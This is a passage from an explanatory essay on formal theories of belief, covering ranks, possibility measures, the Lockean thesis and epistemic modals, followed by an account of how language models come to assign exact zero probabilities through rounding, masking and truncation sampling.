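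Ranks also provide a way to recover when a surprising observation turns out to have been a mistake, which Popper functions don't. Spohn's rule for learning has two inputs, the event learned and a number for how firmly the person now believes it. The rule lowers the ranks of the worlds where the event holds until the lowest is 0, and shifts the ranks of the remaining worlds until the lowest equals the chosen number. The differences in rank within each group stay the same.

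Suppose Nora searched the coat and bag in a hurry and believes with firmness 1 that the key isn't in either. The ranks become 1 for the coat, 2 for the bag, 0 for the front door and ∞ for vanishing. Her son then tells her that he was moving the key between the coat and the bag while she searched. She now believes with firmness 2 that it is in one of them, and the ranks return to their original values of 0, 1, 2 and ∞.

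Possibility theory also has a rule for doubtful observations, but it keeps less information. *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) describes a rule that rescales the worlds that fit the observation by division. The remaining worlds keep their old degrees up to a ceiling equal to the possibility that the observation was wrong. If that possibility is 0.3, the coat and the bag both end up at 0.3. Nora loses the information that the coat was the better guess, and no later correction of this kind can restore it.

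### Maxima instead of sums

Many small probabilities can add up to a large one. If the key could be in any of fifty places, each with probability 0.02, it must be in one of them. Possibilities don't add up this way, because the possibility of a group of outcomes is the maximum of their individual possibilities. Fifty places with possibility 0.2 each have a combined possibility of 0.2, as would fifty thousand. Puzzles about belief and lotteries depend on this difference. It also means that possibilities don't have to shrink when someone divides the worlds more finely. If Nora distinguishes ten compartments in her bag, their probabilities have to add up to 0.1, but each compartment can have possibility 0.4.

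Possibility measures use maxima instead of addition, so they avoid the trouble that infinite sample spaces cause for regular probabilities. For a device that picks a number between 0 and 1, every number can have possibility 1. Parker's dartboard argument also fails for possibility measures, because it relied on addition. With maxima, his equation becomes 1 = max(1, 1), which is true. The drawback is that every stretch of the interval, however short, also has possibility 1.

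Boutilier makes a similar complaint about ordinary open questions. If a person believes neither A nor its negation, both have possibility 1, and the theory can't express that she thinks A is three times as likely as its negation. He therefore uses both possibility and probability, as separate dimensions. Conditioning then works much as it does with a sequence of measures. Possibility determines which worlds to consider, and the ratio formula applies to their weights. Suppose the house also has a back door, equally possible at 0.2, and Nora uses the front door three times as often. After the failed search, her probability for the front door is 3/4. Boutilier gives positive probability only to fully possible worlds, so in his model the bag's degree in the table would have to be 1.

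Evidence also accumulates differently in possibilistic logic, where a conclusion is at least as certain as its weakest premise. If Nora is certain to degree 0.9 of a starting point and of each of nine steps from it to a conclusion, the necessity of the conclusion is at least 0.9. If those numbers are probabilities, each step can lower the guaranteed minimum by another 0.1, so after nine steps the conclusion's probability could be 0. Dubois and Prade acknowledge as a drawback that their rule gives a proof with one weak premise the same weight as a proof with ten equally weak ones.

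Similarly, the usual way to combine reports from two witnesses is to take the lower of the degrees of possibility they give each world, so a second neighbour who repeats the first adds nothing. That is sensible if the neighbours may have talked to each other. If they saw the key separately, this rule ignores the extra evidence, and multiplying the degrees would be better.

With ranks, independent reports do accumulate. Suppose several neighbours tell Nora that they saw a key in her front door. If the key is there, such a report has rank 0, and if it isn't, rank 1. Spohn's version of Bayes' theorem adds these numbers to the earlier ranks and then subtracts the lowest total, so that some world has rank 0 again:

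| | coat | bag | front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any report | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| after one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| after two | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| after three | 1 | 2 | 0 |

After two reports, Nora stops disbelieving that the key is in the door, and after three she believes it. If her credence had been zero, it would have stayed at zero no matter how many neighbours had spoken.

This is consistent with Easwaran's result that ordinary evidence can't raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one, even though ranks can be interpreted in terms of infinitesimals. *Arguing for Decisions* (2013) describes ranks as order-of-magnitude probabilities, with sums in place of products and minima in place of sums. Rank 1 then means a probability of about the size of an infinitesimal ε, and rank 2 means about ε². On this reading, a false report is not ordinary evidence, because its probability is about ε. Each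 report multiplies the odds by about 1/ε, so two are enough to cancel ε². The table's first and last rows also don't describe the same state of mind, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are of the same order of magnitude and a strict translation would give both the coat and the bag rank 0.

### Recovering possibility from probability

If the sample space is finite and the probability measure is regular, the probabilities determine what is possible. An event is possible exactly when its probability is positive, and B is possible given A exactly when P(A and B) is positive. P(A) is then positive too, so the ratio formula gives a positive value for P(B | A). The same holds for a countable sample space if the possible outcomes are exactly those with positive probability.

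Nora's measure isn't regular, so her possibility degrees can't be recovered from her credences, as with the device that may or may not be able to produce 0.5. A neighbour who believes in poltergeists could share Nora's four credences but reverse her possibility degrees for the last two worlds, if she thinks it quite conceivable that keys vanish but impossible that anyone in the house would leave one in a lock. In an uncountable sample space this failure is unavoidable, because no real-valued measure is regular there.

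Even on a finite space, a regular probability measure recovers only yes-or-no possibility, not degrees of possibility. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for the coat, 0.35 for the bag and 0.25 for the desk, and the degrees of possibility follow the same order. The coat is then more possible than "bag or desk", although it is less probable (0.4 against 0.6). Comparisons of possibility and probability always agree only if each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined, as with 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Dubois and Prade call such probabilities "big-stepped".

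Big-stepped probabilities are useful for rules with exceptions. Possibility theory represents "if A, then normally B" as "A and B" being more possible than "A and not B". When van Eijck and Li interpret conditional belief with numerical weights, they require "A and B" to have more total weight than "A and not B", which means that the conditional probability of B given A is above 1/2. The two conditions coincide when probabilities are big-stepped.

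### What does a possibility degree of 0.2 mean?

A credence of 0.2 can be interpreted in terms of bets and a chance of 0.2 in terms of frequencies, but probabilists object that a possibility degree of 0.2 has neither interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody seems to have published an argument that rational degrees of belief must be possibility measures, whereas there are several such arguments for probabilities and at least one for ranking functions. In *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) concede that their theory had fewer operational definitions than its rivals, but they think it should not be rejected for that reason because it is a simple and useful approximation.

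One reply is to drop the numerical values of possibility and keep only their order. According to *Possibility theory and its applications*, this purely ordinal theory has a justification in the style of Leonard Savage, who derived credences from conditions on a person's choices. In the ordinal version, the person ranks actions by cautious or hopeful rules instead of by average payoff. This answers the objection, but an ordinal theory has to condition by the minimum, which has the consequences for irrelevant information described above.

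A second reply, which Giles proposed in 1982, treats the degrees as limits on prices. Nora would pay up to 60 cents, the coat's necessity, for a ticket that pays one euro if the key is in the coat, and would sell that ticket only for a full euro, the coat's possibility. She would pay nothing for a similar ticket on the front door and would sell it for no less than 20 cents. The possibility row then allows any probability measure that never exceeds it, including Nora's credences. A degree of 0.2 for the front door means that its probability lies between 0 and 0.2.

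Dubois and colleagues prefer to keep a single price for each bet, but deny that it reveals everything a person believes. Someone who bets evenly on two outcomes may know that they are equally likely or know nothing about them. They therefore look for the state of mind with the weakest assumptions that would lead to the observed bets, and prove that it is always a possibility measure. To find a world's degree of possibility, they compare its betting probability with that of every world, including itself, take the smaller number each time, and add the results. For Nora's credences this gives 1 for the coat, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the bag, and 0 for both the front door and vanishing.

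Suppose 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 are the proportions in a long record of lost keys. For frequencies like these, Dubois and colleagues start from statistics and choose the most informative possibility measure that never falls below the probabilities. When the probabilities are distinct, a world's degree of possibility is its own probability plus that of everything less probable. The bag gets 0.1 this time, and the front door and vanishing again get 0. Worlds with high degrees form something like a confidence interval, the range that statisticians give for an unknown quantity, but nobody has to choose a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, in advance.

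These proposals give the numbers a meaning, but they don't help with a possible event that has probability zero. Neither of the last two recipes can produce the table's 0.2 from Nora's credences. Running the betting recipe backwards doesn't help either, because it turns degrees of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 into betting probabilities of about 0.77, 0.17, 0.07 and 0. If Nora had those degrees, she would pay about seven cents for a one-euro ticket on the front door. In a finite model, that account gives every possible event a positive betting probability. Only the order of the degrees, or a range of probabilities that includes zero, allows a possible event to have probability zero, which is the case that made conditional possibility attractive.

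Ranks can be measured without bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests measuring the rank of a claim by counting the independent, minimally reliable witnesses who would have to assert it before the person stopped disbelieving it. In the example of the neighbours, that number is two for the front door. Real witnesses are rarely independent or equally reliable, so the count is mostly hypothetical, but so are bets on where someone's keys are. Frequencies are harder to deal with, and Spohn grants that he doesn't see how to handle statistical data with ranks. For example, a record that the key was in the coat 90 times out of 100 has no obvious place in a ranking function.

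## Is belief high probability, or the ruling out of possibilities?

Before Nora searched for her key, her credence that it was in her coat was 0.9. Her ranks also implied that she believed outright that it was there, because she gave every other place a rank above zero. Philosophers disagree about how these two descriptions of her state of mind are related. Two people could share every credence and still believe different things, unless beliefs are just credences of some kind, in which case a person's credences settle what she believes.

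### Belief as high credence

According to the Lockean thesis, to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold. The thesis is named after the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who wrote about degrees of assent. As Michael Titelbaum explains in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), the threshold is usually well above 1/2 but below 1, and it may depend on the context. Once we know the threshold, we can work out everything someone believes from her credences.

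The standard problem for this view is a lottery, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, exactly one will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. A person who knows that the lottery is fair has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, so she believes it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. She also believes that one of the tickets will win, so her 1,001 beliefs can't all be true.

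The trouble comes from combining beliefs. Her credence that k particular tickets will all lose is 1 − k/1,000. For ten tickets this is 0.99, which just reaches the threshold, and for eleven it is 0.989, which doesn't. So she believes that tickets 1 to 10 will all lose and that ticket 11 will lose, but not that tickets 1 to 11 will all lose.

Raising the threshold only means that the example needs more tickets, and lowering it means that fewer will do. With van Eijck and Li's threshold of 1/2, three tickets are enough, since each loses with probability 2/3. In their logic, no one can believe both a claim and its negation, but someone can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B".

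David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, makes this seem less strange. Someone who has written a long book is confident of each claim in it, but also that at least one of them is false. She seems modest rather than confused, and some Lockeans conclude that rational people needn't believe the conjunction of everything they believe.

But people constantly draw conclusions from several beliefs together. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in "A or B" and 0.8 in "not A". Her credence in B can then be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. If the threshold for belief is 0.75, she believes both premises but may not believe B, even though it follows from them. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, uses the same numbers to ask what it would mean to reason with credences instead of beliefs.

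Williamson also denies that a very high credence amounts to a belief. His character Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows her chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she forms no belief about whether her ticket will lose. The ticket then wins. Williamson says Lottie wasn't mistaken about anything, because the chance was 0.9999, whereas anyone who believed the ticket would lose was mistaken.

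A Lockean can reply that Lottie did believe it, whatever she told herself, and that her belief was reasonable but false, so the example doesn't refute the thesis. But a Lockean does have to deny that anyone can suspend judgement about something while giving it a credence of 0.9999, and people seem to withhold belief on purpose even when their credence is high. Williamson describes a juror whose credence in the defendant's guilt rises with the evidence, but who holds off believing it until she has heard the closing arguments.

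### Belief as certainty

A stricter view identifies belief with credence 1. The 1,000-ticket lottery then poses no problem, because nobody has credence 1 that a given ticket will lose. On this view, someone who believes each claim on a list also believes that all of them are true together, and countable additivity extends this even to an infinite list.

If belief required credence 1, people would believe very little. Nora would believe that her key was in her coat or her bag, but not that it was in her coat. Credence 1 also doesn't rule out every other possibility.

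Williamson's example is Indira, who knows that someone will toss a fair coin forever. She has credence 1 that tails will come up at least once. If credence 1 ruled out an endless run of heads, it would also rule out every other exact sequence, and she knows that some sequence will occur. This is the same problem as in the lottery, but raising the threshold can't solve it because the threshold is already 1. Countable additivity doesn't help either, because there are uncountably many sequences.

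Indira therefore has to treat some outcomes as possible even though she gives them probability zero. Williamson concludes that she can have credence 1 in at least one tail without believing that there will be one. Suppose her friend Ravi has the same credences about the coin but has made up his mind that tails will turn up sooner or later. He has a belief that she lacks, and you couldn't tell this from their credences about the coin.

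If all credences were regular, this couldn't happen. A person would have credence 1 in a claim only if she had ruled out every alternative to it, so the certainty view would give the same results as a view on which believing something means ruling out the alternatives. But in Indira's case regularity requires an infinitesimal credence in endless heads, which brings back the conflict with symmetry.

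Another response is to treat the view as a rule about what people may believe. Credence 1 would then permit belief without requiring it, so both Indira and Ravi could be rational. The permission would still have to be limited, because someone who used it for every sequence would rule them all out. Anyone who gives this response also concedes that credences don't determine beliefs.

### Belief as exclusion

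Staffel (2019), in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, distinguishes belief from high credence by how people use them in reasoning. Someone who relies on a belief in p takes p for granted and treats the alternatives as ruled out, whereas someone who reasons with a high credence in p still gives the alternatives a little weight.

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, adopts this idea and illustrates it with two fans of the Boston Red Sox, who won baseball's World Series in 2004. Each fan can choose one of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, and the second pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that the second bet can't pay less than the first and might pay more. Mack wonders whether the Red Sox actually won in 2005. He decides that they very probably won in 2004, so the second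 bet is very probably better. Both fans choose the second bet, but only Sully reasons from the belief that the Red Sox won in 2004.

On the exclusion view, a complete list of someone's credences doesn't settle what they believe. A proposition that is believed can have a lower credence than one that isn't. Sully remembers a baseball result from many years ago and relies on it, though his credence in it may well be below 0.9999. Lottie has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose, but she doesn't rely on its losing.

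The view also gives a sensible account of the 1,000-ticket lottery. Someone deciding whether she can afford a car can ignore the possibility that her ticket will win. But if she is thinking about the draw itself, she can't treat all 1,000 tickets as losers, because that would leave no possible outcomes.

It is less clear how firmly a person must rely on a claim to believe it. Williamson says that reliance comes in degrees and that people are usually less willing to rely on something when the stakes are high. Weatherson compares beliefs to maps. When he was growing up in Melbourne, most drivers used the same street directory, but it would have been a poor guide for a hike. He thinks that what people take as given similarly changes, in normal cases, with the question they are trying to answer.

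Williamson and Weatherson disagree about whether people believe the simplified theories they use. Engineers calculate with Newton's mechanics although they know it is strictly false. Williamson says they don't believe it, because they are really relying on the belief that it is a good enough approximation. Weatherson says he does believe the simple supply-and-demand models he uses when he reads the news, but stops believing them when the question gets harder. Williamson's answer seems better for the engineers, since it is odd to attribute to people a belief they would immediately deny.

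John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that the ordinary word "believe" means something much weaker. "Mary believes it's raining, but she's not sure" sounds fine. A television pundit can say "I think Tranmere will win" when she considers that football team only the likeliest winner of many, with a probability far below 1/2. Weatherson replies that he is interested in the state of mind that amounts to knowledge when all goes well, whatever English speakers call it. Williamson thinks that the word's meaning varies with context. A preacher who tells a congregation that they've got to believe they can be saved is asking for more than a judgment that it's likely.

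Philosophers often say that ruling out possibilities saves effort, since a person who ignores improbable cases has less to calculate. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, reports Staffel's finding that if beliefs help people update their credences in the way her own model describes, the calculation is just as intractable as exact updating by the ratio formula. Kinney proposes a different account. Even if no such account works, Sully and Mack would still be reasoning differently.

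### Keeping both logic and degrees

The exclusion view makes it easy to combine beliefs, but it says little about how strong they are. Two theories try to provide both.

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps the Lockean thesis but lets the threshold depend on the person's credences. She takes the actual world to be in a certain set of worlds, and she believes whatever follows from that. The set has to be stable, meaning that its probability stays above 1/2 when she learns anything that has positive probability and is true in at least one world in the set.

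Suppose Nora's credences are 0.4 for the coat, 0.35 for the bag and 0.25 for the desk. The set containing the coat and bag worlds has probability 0.75. Of the evidence compatible with this set, learning that the key isn't in the coat would lower its probability the most, to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.25), or about 0.58. The set is therefore stable, and Nora can believe that the key isn't in the desk. Her threshold is then 0.75. Any event that leaves out the coat or the bag has a probability of at most 0.65, so every event that reaches the threshold follows from "coat or bag". This means that any combination of her beliefs also reaches the threshold.

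With finitely many worlds of positive probability, a set that excludes some of them is stable if each world in it is more probable than all the excluded worlds together. In the lottery, each ticket wins with probability 0.001. Excluding even one ticket leaves 0.001 outside the set, and no remaining ticket is more probable than that. So someone who asks which ticket will win can't believe that any particular ticket will lose. But if she asks only whether ticket 7 will win, there are two worlds, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, and she can believe that it will lose.

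Beliefs therefore depend on how finely a person divides the possibilities. If Nora distinguishes ten equally likely compartments in her bag, each has probability 0.035. This is less than the desk's 0.25, so she can no longer believe that the key isn't in the desk, although she has learned nothing about the desk. Cases like this support the argument in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for everyday purposes.

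On this theory too, a person's credences don't fully determine her beliefs. Her beliefs also depend on how she divides the possibilities and, if several sets are stable, which one she uses. With Nora's original credences of 0.9 and 0.1, both "coat" and "coat or bag" are stable.

Spohn's ranking functions treat belief as the ruling out of possibilities. They rank claims by how firmly a person disbelieves them, and a person believes a claim if its negation has a rank above zero. The rank of "not A or not B" is the lower of the ranks of "not A" and "not B", so anyone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". In a fair lottery, the claim that a ticket will win has the same rank for every ticket, and that rank must be zero because some possible world must have rank zero. So a person doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, however many tickets there are.

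Credences don't determine ranks, just as they don't determine degrees of possibility. Nora's credence of 0.1 that the key is in the bag is compatible with giving that possibility rank 1, in which case she believes that the key is in her coat, or rank 0, in which case she has no opinion about whether it is in the coat or the bag. Spohn's theory provides logical closure and degrees of belief, but someone who also wants credences has to add them separately.

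### What "might" adds

If belief rules possibilities out, there should be a way to say that someone's beliefs leave a possibility open. Schwarz points out in *Duals of knowledge and belief* that English has no single verb for this. On the usual possible-worlds account, Betty believes that it is snowing if it is snowing in every world compatible with her beliefs. The dual of belief would require it to be snowing in at least one of those worlds, which we would naturally express as "Betty believes that it might be snowing". "Believes that" and "believes that it might" are then duals, as necessity and possibility measures are.

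This phrase seems to describe a belief about what is possible, not merely a gap in Betty's beliefs. Schwarz argues that the two are equivalent if people have complete and accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, as a standard logic of belief assumes. A reader of his blog objected that Betty may never have thought about the weather. Her beliefs would then be compatible with snow, but it would be odd to say that she believes it might be snowing. Schwarz answers that she believes it implicitly, though he admits that when people talk about belief, they usually mean explicit belief.

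The word "might" also provides evidence against the Lockean thesis. In *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals*, Holliday and Mandelkern (2022) observe that it sounds contradictory to say that Liam believes Sue is the winner and also believes that she might not be. If belief were only high credence, this would sound ordinary, because someone with a credence of 0.99 that Sue is the winner should accept that she might not be. On the exclusion view, the two beliefs conflict because the first rules out a possibility that the second leaves open. The sentence about Mary and the rain supports the opposite conclusion, so the linguistic evidence fits best with Williamson's view that "believe" has stronger and weaker uses.

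In *Epistemic Modal Credence*, Goldstein examines a simple view of how confident someone should be that something *might* be the case. If her credence in A is above 0, her credence in "it might be that A" should be 1, and otherwise it should be 0. Similarly, her credence in "it must be that A" should be 1 if her credence in A is 1, and otherwise it should be 0.

This answer conflicts with the usual rule for learning. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die and hidden the result. An onlooker has a credence of 1/2 in "even" and 0 in "it must be even". If she learned that the result was even, she would be certain of both. So her credence in "it must be even" given "even" should apparently be 1. But then her credence in "it must be even" should already be at least 1/2, rather than 0.

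Goldstein solves this by giving credences to pairs of a world and an information state, the set of worlds that the available information leaves open. The truth of "even" depends on the world, while the truth of "it must be even" depends on the information state. At first, the onlooker's information state contains all six faces. Ordinary conditioning on "even" removes the pairs with an odd world but leaves the odd faces in the information state, so "it must be even" is still false. Goldstein adds a second step that removes the odd faces from the information state as well. Credences in claims without "might" or "must" are the same as under ordinary conditioning.

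The simple answer also has a problem. People sometimes seem unsure whether something might be true, but the simple answer allows them only a credence of 0 or 1 that it might be. Goldstein considers the reasons for accepting this answer plausible but not conclusive. It is attractive because people's ordinary credences would determine all their credences about what might be the case.

But this doesn't work for null possibilities. Goldstein gives the example of a dart landing exactly on 1/2, which a person should still treat as a live possibility. Goldstein suggests adding to the model a set of live possibilities that has probability 1 but can contain null outcomes. Indira then has credence 0 that the coin will land heads forever, but credence 1 that it *might*. Ravi has credence 0 in both. Listing their credences in "might" claims shows the difference between them, but only because the model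 already specifies which possibilities each has left open.

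## When does a neural network give an outcome probability zero?

Indira gave an endless run of heads probability zero but still treated it as possible. This can't happen with the next token in an ordinary language model, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Exact zeros elsewhere in neural networks come from rounding, rules that programmers add, or infinite sample spaces.

### Why softmax never gives zero

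The scores that a language model computes for the tokens can be any real numbers. If they are z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, softmax gives token i the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …).

The exponential function is positive for every real number, so every token with a finite score gets a positive probability. Only a score of minus infinity would produce a zero. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores. If one token scores 30 less than another, it is exp(−30), or about 10⁻¹³, times as probable.

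Training also penalises a model for giving a very small probability to a token that appears in the training text. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and about 30 for a probability of 10⁻¹³. The loss would be infinite for a probability of zero, so it in effect enforces Cromwell's rule.

Older language models often produced zeros. An n-gram model counts which words followed each run of n − 1 words in its training text. Most combinations never occur there, so the raw counts give them probability zero, and one new combination makes the loss infinite. Modellers avoid this by "smoothing", for example by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, generated text from a 5-gram model with and without smoothing. The unsmoothed model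 produced a fairly coherent passage about a flight controller for a small drone, while the smoothed model began a medical description that soon turned into a jumble of words such as "uncle", "Volvo" and "prostate". Once the smoothed model had drawn a word that never followed the previous four in training, it had no useful counts for the next word.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The last token is a special one that marks the end of the text. All these factors are positive, so every finite text has positive probability. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which can form about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. GPT-2 assigns a positive probability to every one of them, though almost all are gibberish.

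The support of such a model therefore gives no information about what is possible. Any two softmax models with the same vocabulary have the same support, even if one was trained on a library of text and the other has random weights. The probabilities are regular, as many philosophers want credences to be, but this follows from the softmax formula, not from anything the network has learned. If a model distinguishes impossible sentences from merely improbable ones, the difference must be in the sizes of the probabilities or in the network's internal activations.

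### Rounding

These results assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of bits. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. A token therefore gets probability zero if its score is more than about 104 below the top token's. In the standard 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gap of about 17 is enough. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in machine learning, covers a much wider range with less precision, so the gap must exceed about 93. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) uses a lower threshold of about 88 for 32-bit numbers, excluding those so small that the format can store them only at reduced precision.

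This kind of zero comes from the number format, since the same network with the same input would give a positive probability if the computer used more bits. Programs can avoid it by storing the logarithm of the probability, which is practically necessary for long texts. If 400 tokens have an average probability of about 0.1, the whole text has a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small even for a 64-bit number.

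Probabilities round to 1 much sooner than they round to 0, because the numbers a computer can store are much farther apart near 1 than near 0. Barron and colleagues calculate that in 32-bit arithmetic the top token's probability becomes exactly 1 when the other tokens' probabilities total less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In bfloat16, the threshold is about 0.4 per cent. In one of their examples, three options have scores of 9, −9 and −9. Standard 32-bit software gives the first option probability 1 and the other two about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each. An outcome with probability 1 then has alternatives with positive probability, which breaks Kolmogorov's addition rule.

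These errors can affect training. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes how the loss becomes exactly zero when the correct answer's probability rounds to 1. The training signal for the correct answer then disappears, but Barron and colleagues point out that the signals for the wrong answers remain. They trained small networks to find the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. With the standard formula, accuracy on new examples fell from 61 to 23 per cent when the rounding began, but it rose to 85 per cent with a formula that avoids adding tiny numbers to 1.

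### Excluding tokens on purpose

Programmers can also produce exact zeros deliberately. If a program needs a die roll as its answer, it can set the score of every token except "1" to "6" to minus infinity, and softmax then gives the excluded tokens probability zero. *FlashSampling* (2026) describes this masking for banned tokens and for text that has to follow a formal grammar. The zeros come from a rule about permitted answers, and the model may have given an excluded token a substantial probability before the mask.

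Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can output zeros, such as sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The amount is set so that the results sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, it subtracts 0.25 and gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Sparsemax needs a different training loss, because the usual one would be infinite whenever a token with probability zero occurred.

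The most common zeros of this kind come from sampling rules. Many text generators set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero at each step, rescale the rest to sum to one and then draw a token. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) defines the main rules. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one. Hewitt and colleagues propose ε-sampling, which keeps every token above a fixed probability.

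The rules can disagree about the same token. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, list GPT-2's probabilities for the next token after "My name". They are 0.96 for "is", 0.032 for "'s", 0.0012 for "was", 0.0010 for a comma and 0.00077 for "isn" (as in "isn't"). Applying the rules to these numbers gives:

| rule | setting | tokens kept |
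|---|---|---|
| top-k | k = 3 | is, 's, was |
| top-p | p = 0.95 | is |
| min-p | one-tenth of the highest | is |
| ε-sampling | above 0.0009 | is, 's, was, comma |

"My name was" is perfectly good English, but two of these rules give "was" probability zero.

Many programs divide all the scores by a number called the temperature, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Temperature alone never produces a zero, but applying it before or after top-p can change which tokens get one. If a program applies a temperature of 2 before top-p, "is" no longer has 95 per cent of the probability, and top-p also keeps "was". If it applies top-p first, only "is" remains and the temperature has no effect. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* notes that truncating first is the default in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. It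 also describes two rules from 2026, p-less sampling and Min-k, whose choice of tokens does not depend on temperature. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that adjusts how many tokens to keep according to the model's uncertainty and the reward on the task. These rules may improve the text, but the tokens they keep are still not a list of what is possible.

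In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often these rules exclude words that people wrote. They ran five open models on human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports, and checked whether each rule would have excluded each token. Top-k with k = 10 excluded about 18 per cent of the tokens. Top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9 each excluded about 8 per cent. The writer's token was usually the model's first or second choice, but its average rank was between 50 and 155 because a few tokens ranked very low. If a rule excluded 8 per cent of tokens independently of one another, the model could generate only about one in 4,000 human-written passages of 100 tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions may not be independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. Rules with a fixed minimum probability excluded fewer tokens,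 but even the best of them excluded 4 to 5 per cent.

### When do the surviving tokens have positive true probability?

Truncation can drop possible tokens, but it may still guarantee that the tokens it keeps are possible. Finlayson and colleagues prove a result of this kind, assuming that the model never underestimates the logarithm of a next token's "true" probability by more than some amount δ. Each token's probability in the model is then at least exp(−δ) times its true probability.

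Suppose a token has true probability zero. The true probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1, so the model gives them a total probability of at least exp(−δ). That leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for the first token. A rule that keeps only tokens to which the model gives more than 1 − exp(−δ) therefore never keeps a token with true probability zero.

The theorem is correct, but it relies on a strong assumption. If the model can underestimate some tokens by a factor of two, the threshold is 1/2, and at most one token can exceed it. For a threshold of 0.0009, which is typical of ε-sampling, the model would have to give every token at least 99.91 per cent of its true probability. No model is likely to be that accurate for every rare word.

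Hewitt and colleagues justify much lower thresholds by assuming that the model's output is a smoothed version of the true distribution, formed by mixing it with a nearly uniform one. Suppose the true distribution has a weight of 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The model then gives each token at least 0.8 times its true probability. With only this bound, the theorem of Finlayson and colleagues requires a threshold of 0.2, because all the remaining probability might be on a single wrong token. If the remainder is spread evenly, a wrong token gets only 0.2/50,000, or 0.000004, which is well below practical thresholds. The usual rules therefore depend on the model's errors being thinly spread, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as an idealised assumption.

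Neither result shows that the dropped tokens are impossible. Finlayson and colleagues stress that any threshold also discards some tokens with positive true probability, and they propose a more selective method. A language model computes tens of thousands of scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), so it cannot produce every possible distribution. If the model has minimised its loss perfectly, this limit restricts what the true distribution can be. The method keeps a token only if every distribution that fits these restrictions and a bound on the model's errors gives that token a positive probability. In their toy example, three tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the method rejects the token at 0.33 but keeps the one at 0.17. Human judges slightly preferred the text it produced.

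Finlayson and colleagues admit that the meaning of "true probability" is unclear for natural language, and suggest using the distribution that internet text comes from. On that reading, a token has positive true probability if someone might write it, whether or not the resulting sentence could be true. Given a prompt about the capital of Ghana, their method keeps both "Acc", the start of Accra, and "Kum", the start of Kumasi. People do mistake Kumasi for the capital, so keeping "Kum" is correct by the method's own standard.

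### Endless text

A model that gives every token a positive probability can still give probability zero to a text that never ends. If a model stops with probability 1/2 at each step, an endless text has probability zero for the same reason an endless run of heads does, even though the text could continue at every step.

Endless text can also have positive probability if the model becomes less likely to stop as the text gets longer. Suppose it stops at step t with probability 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, and so on. The probability that it is still writing after n steps is

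3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (n + 2)/(2n + 2),

which approaches 1/2. Endless text therefore has probability 1/2, although the model could have stopped at every step. If the vocabulary contains only one token besides the end marker, a single endless text has all of that probability. If there are two such tokens and the model always chooses evenly between them, each endless text has probability zero and all of them together have probability 1/2.

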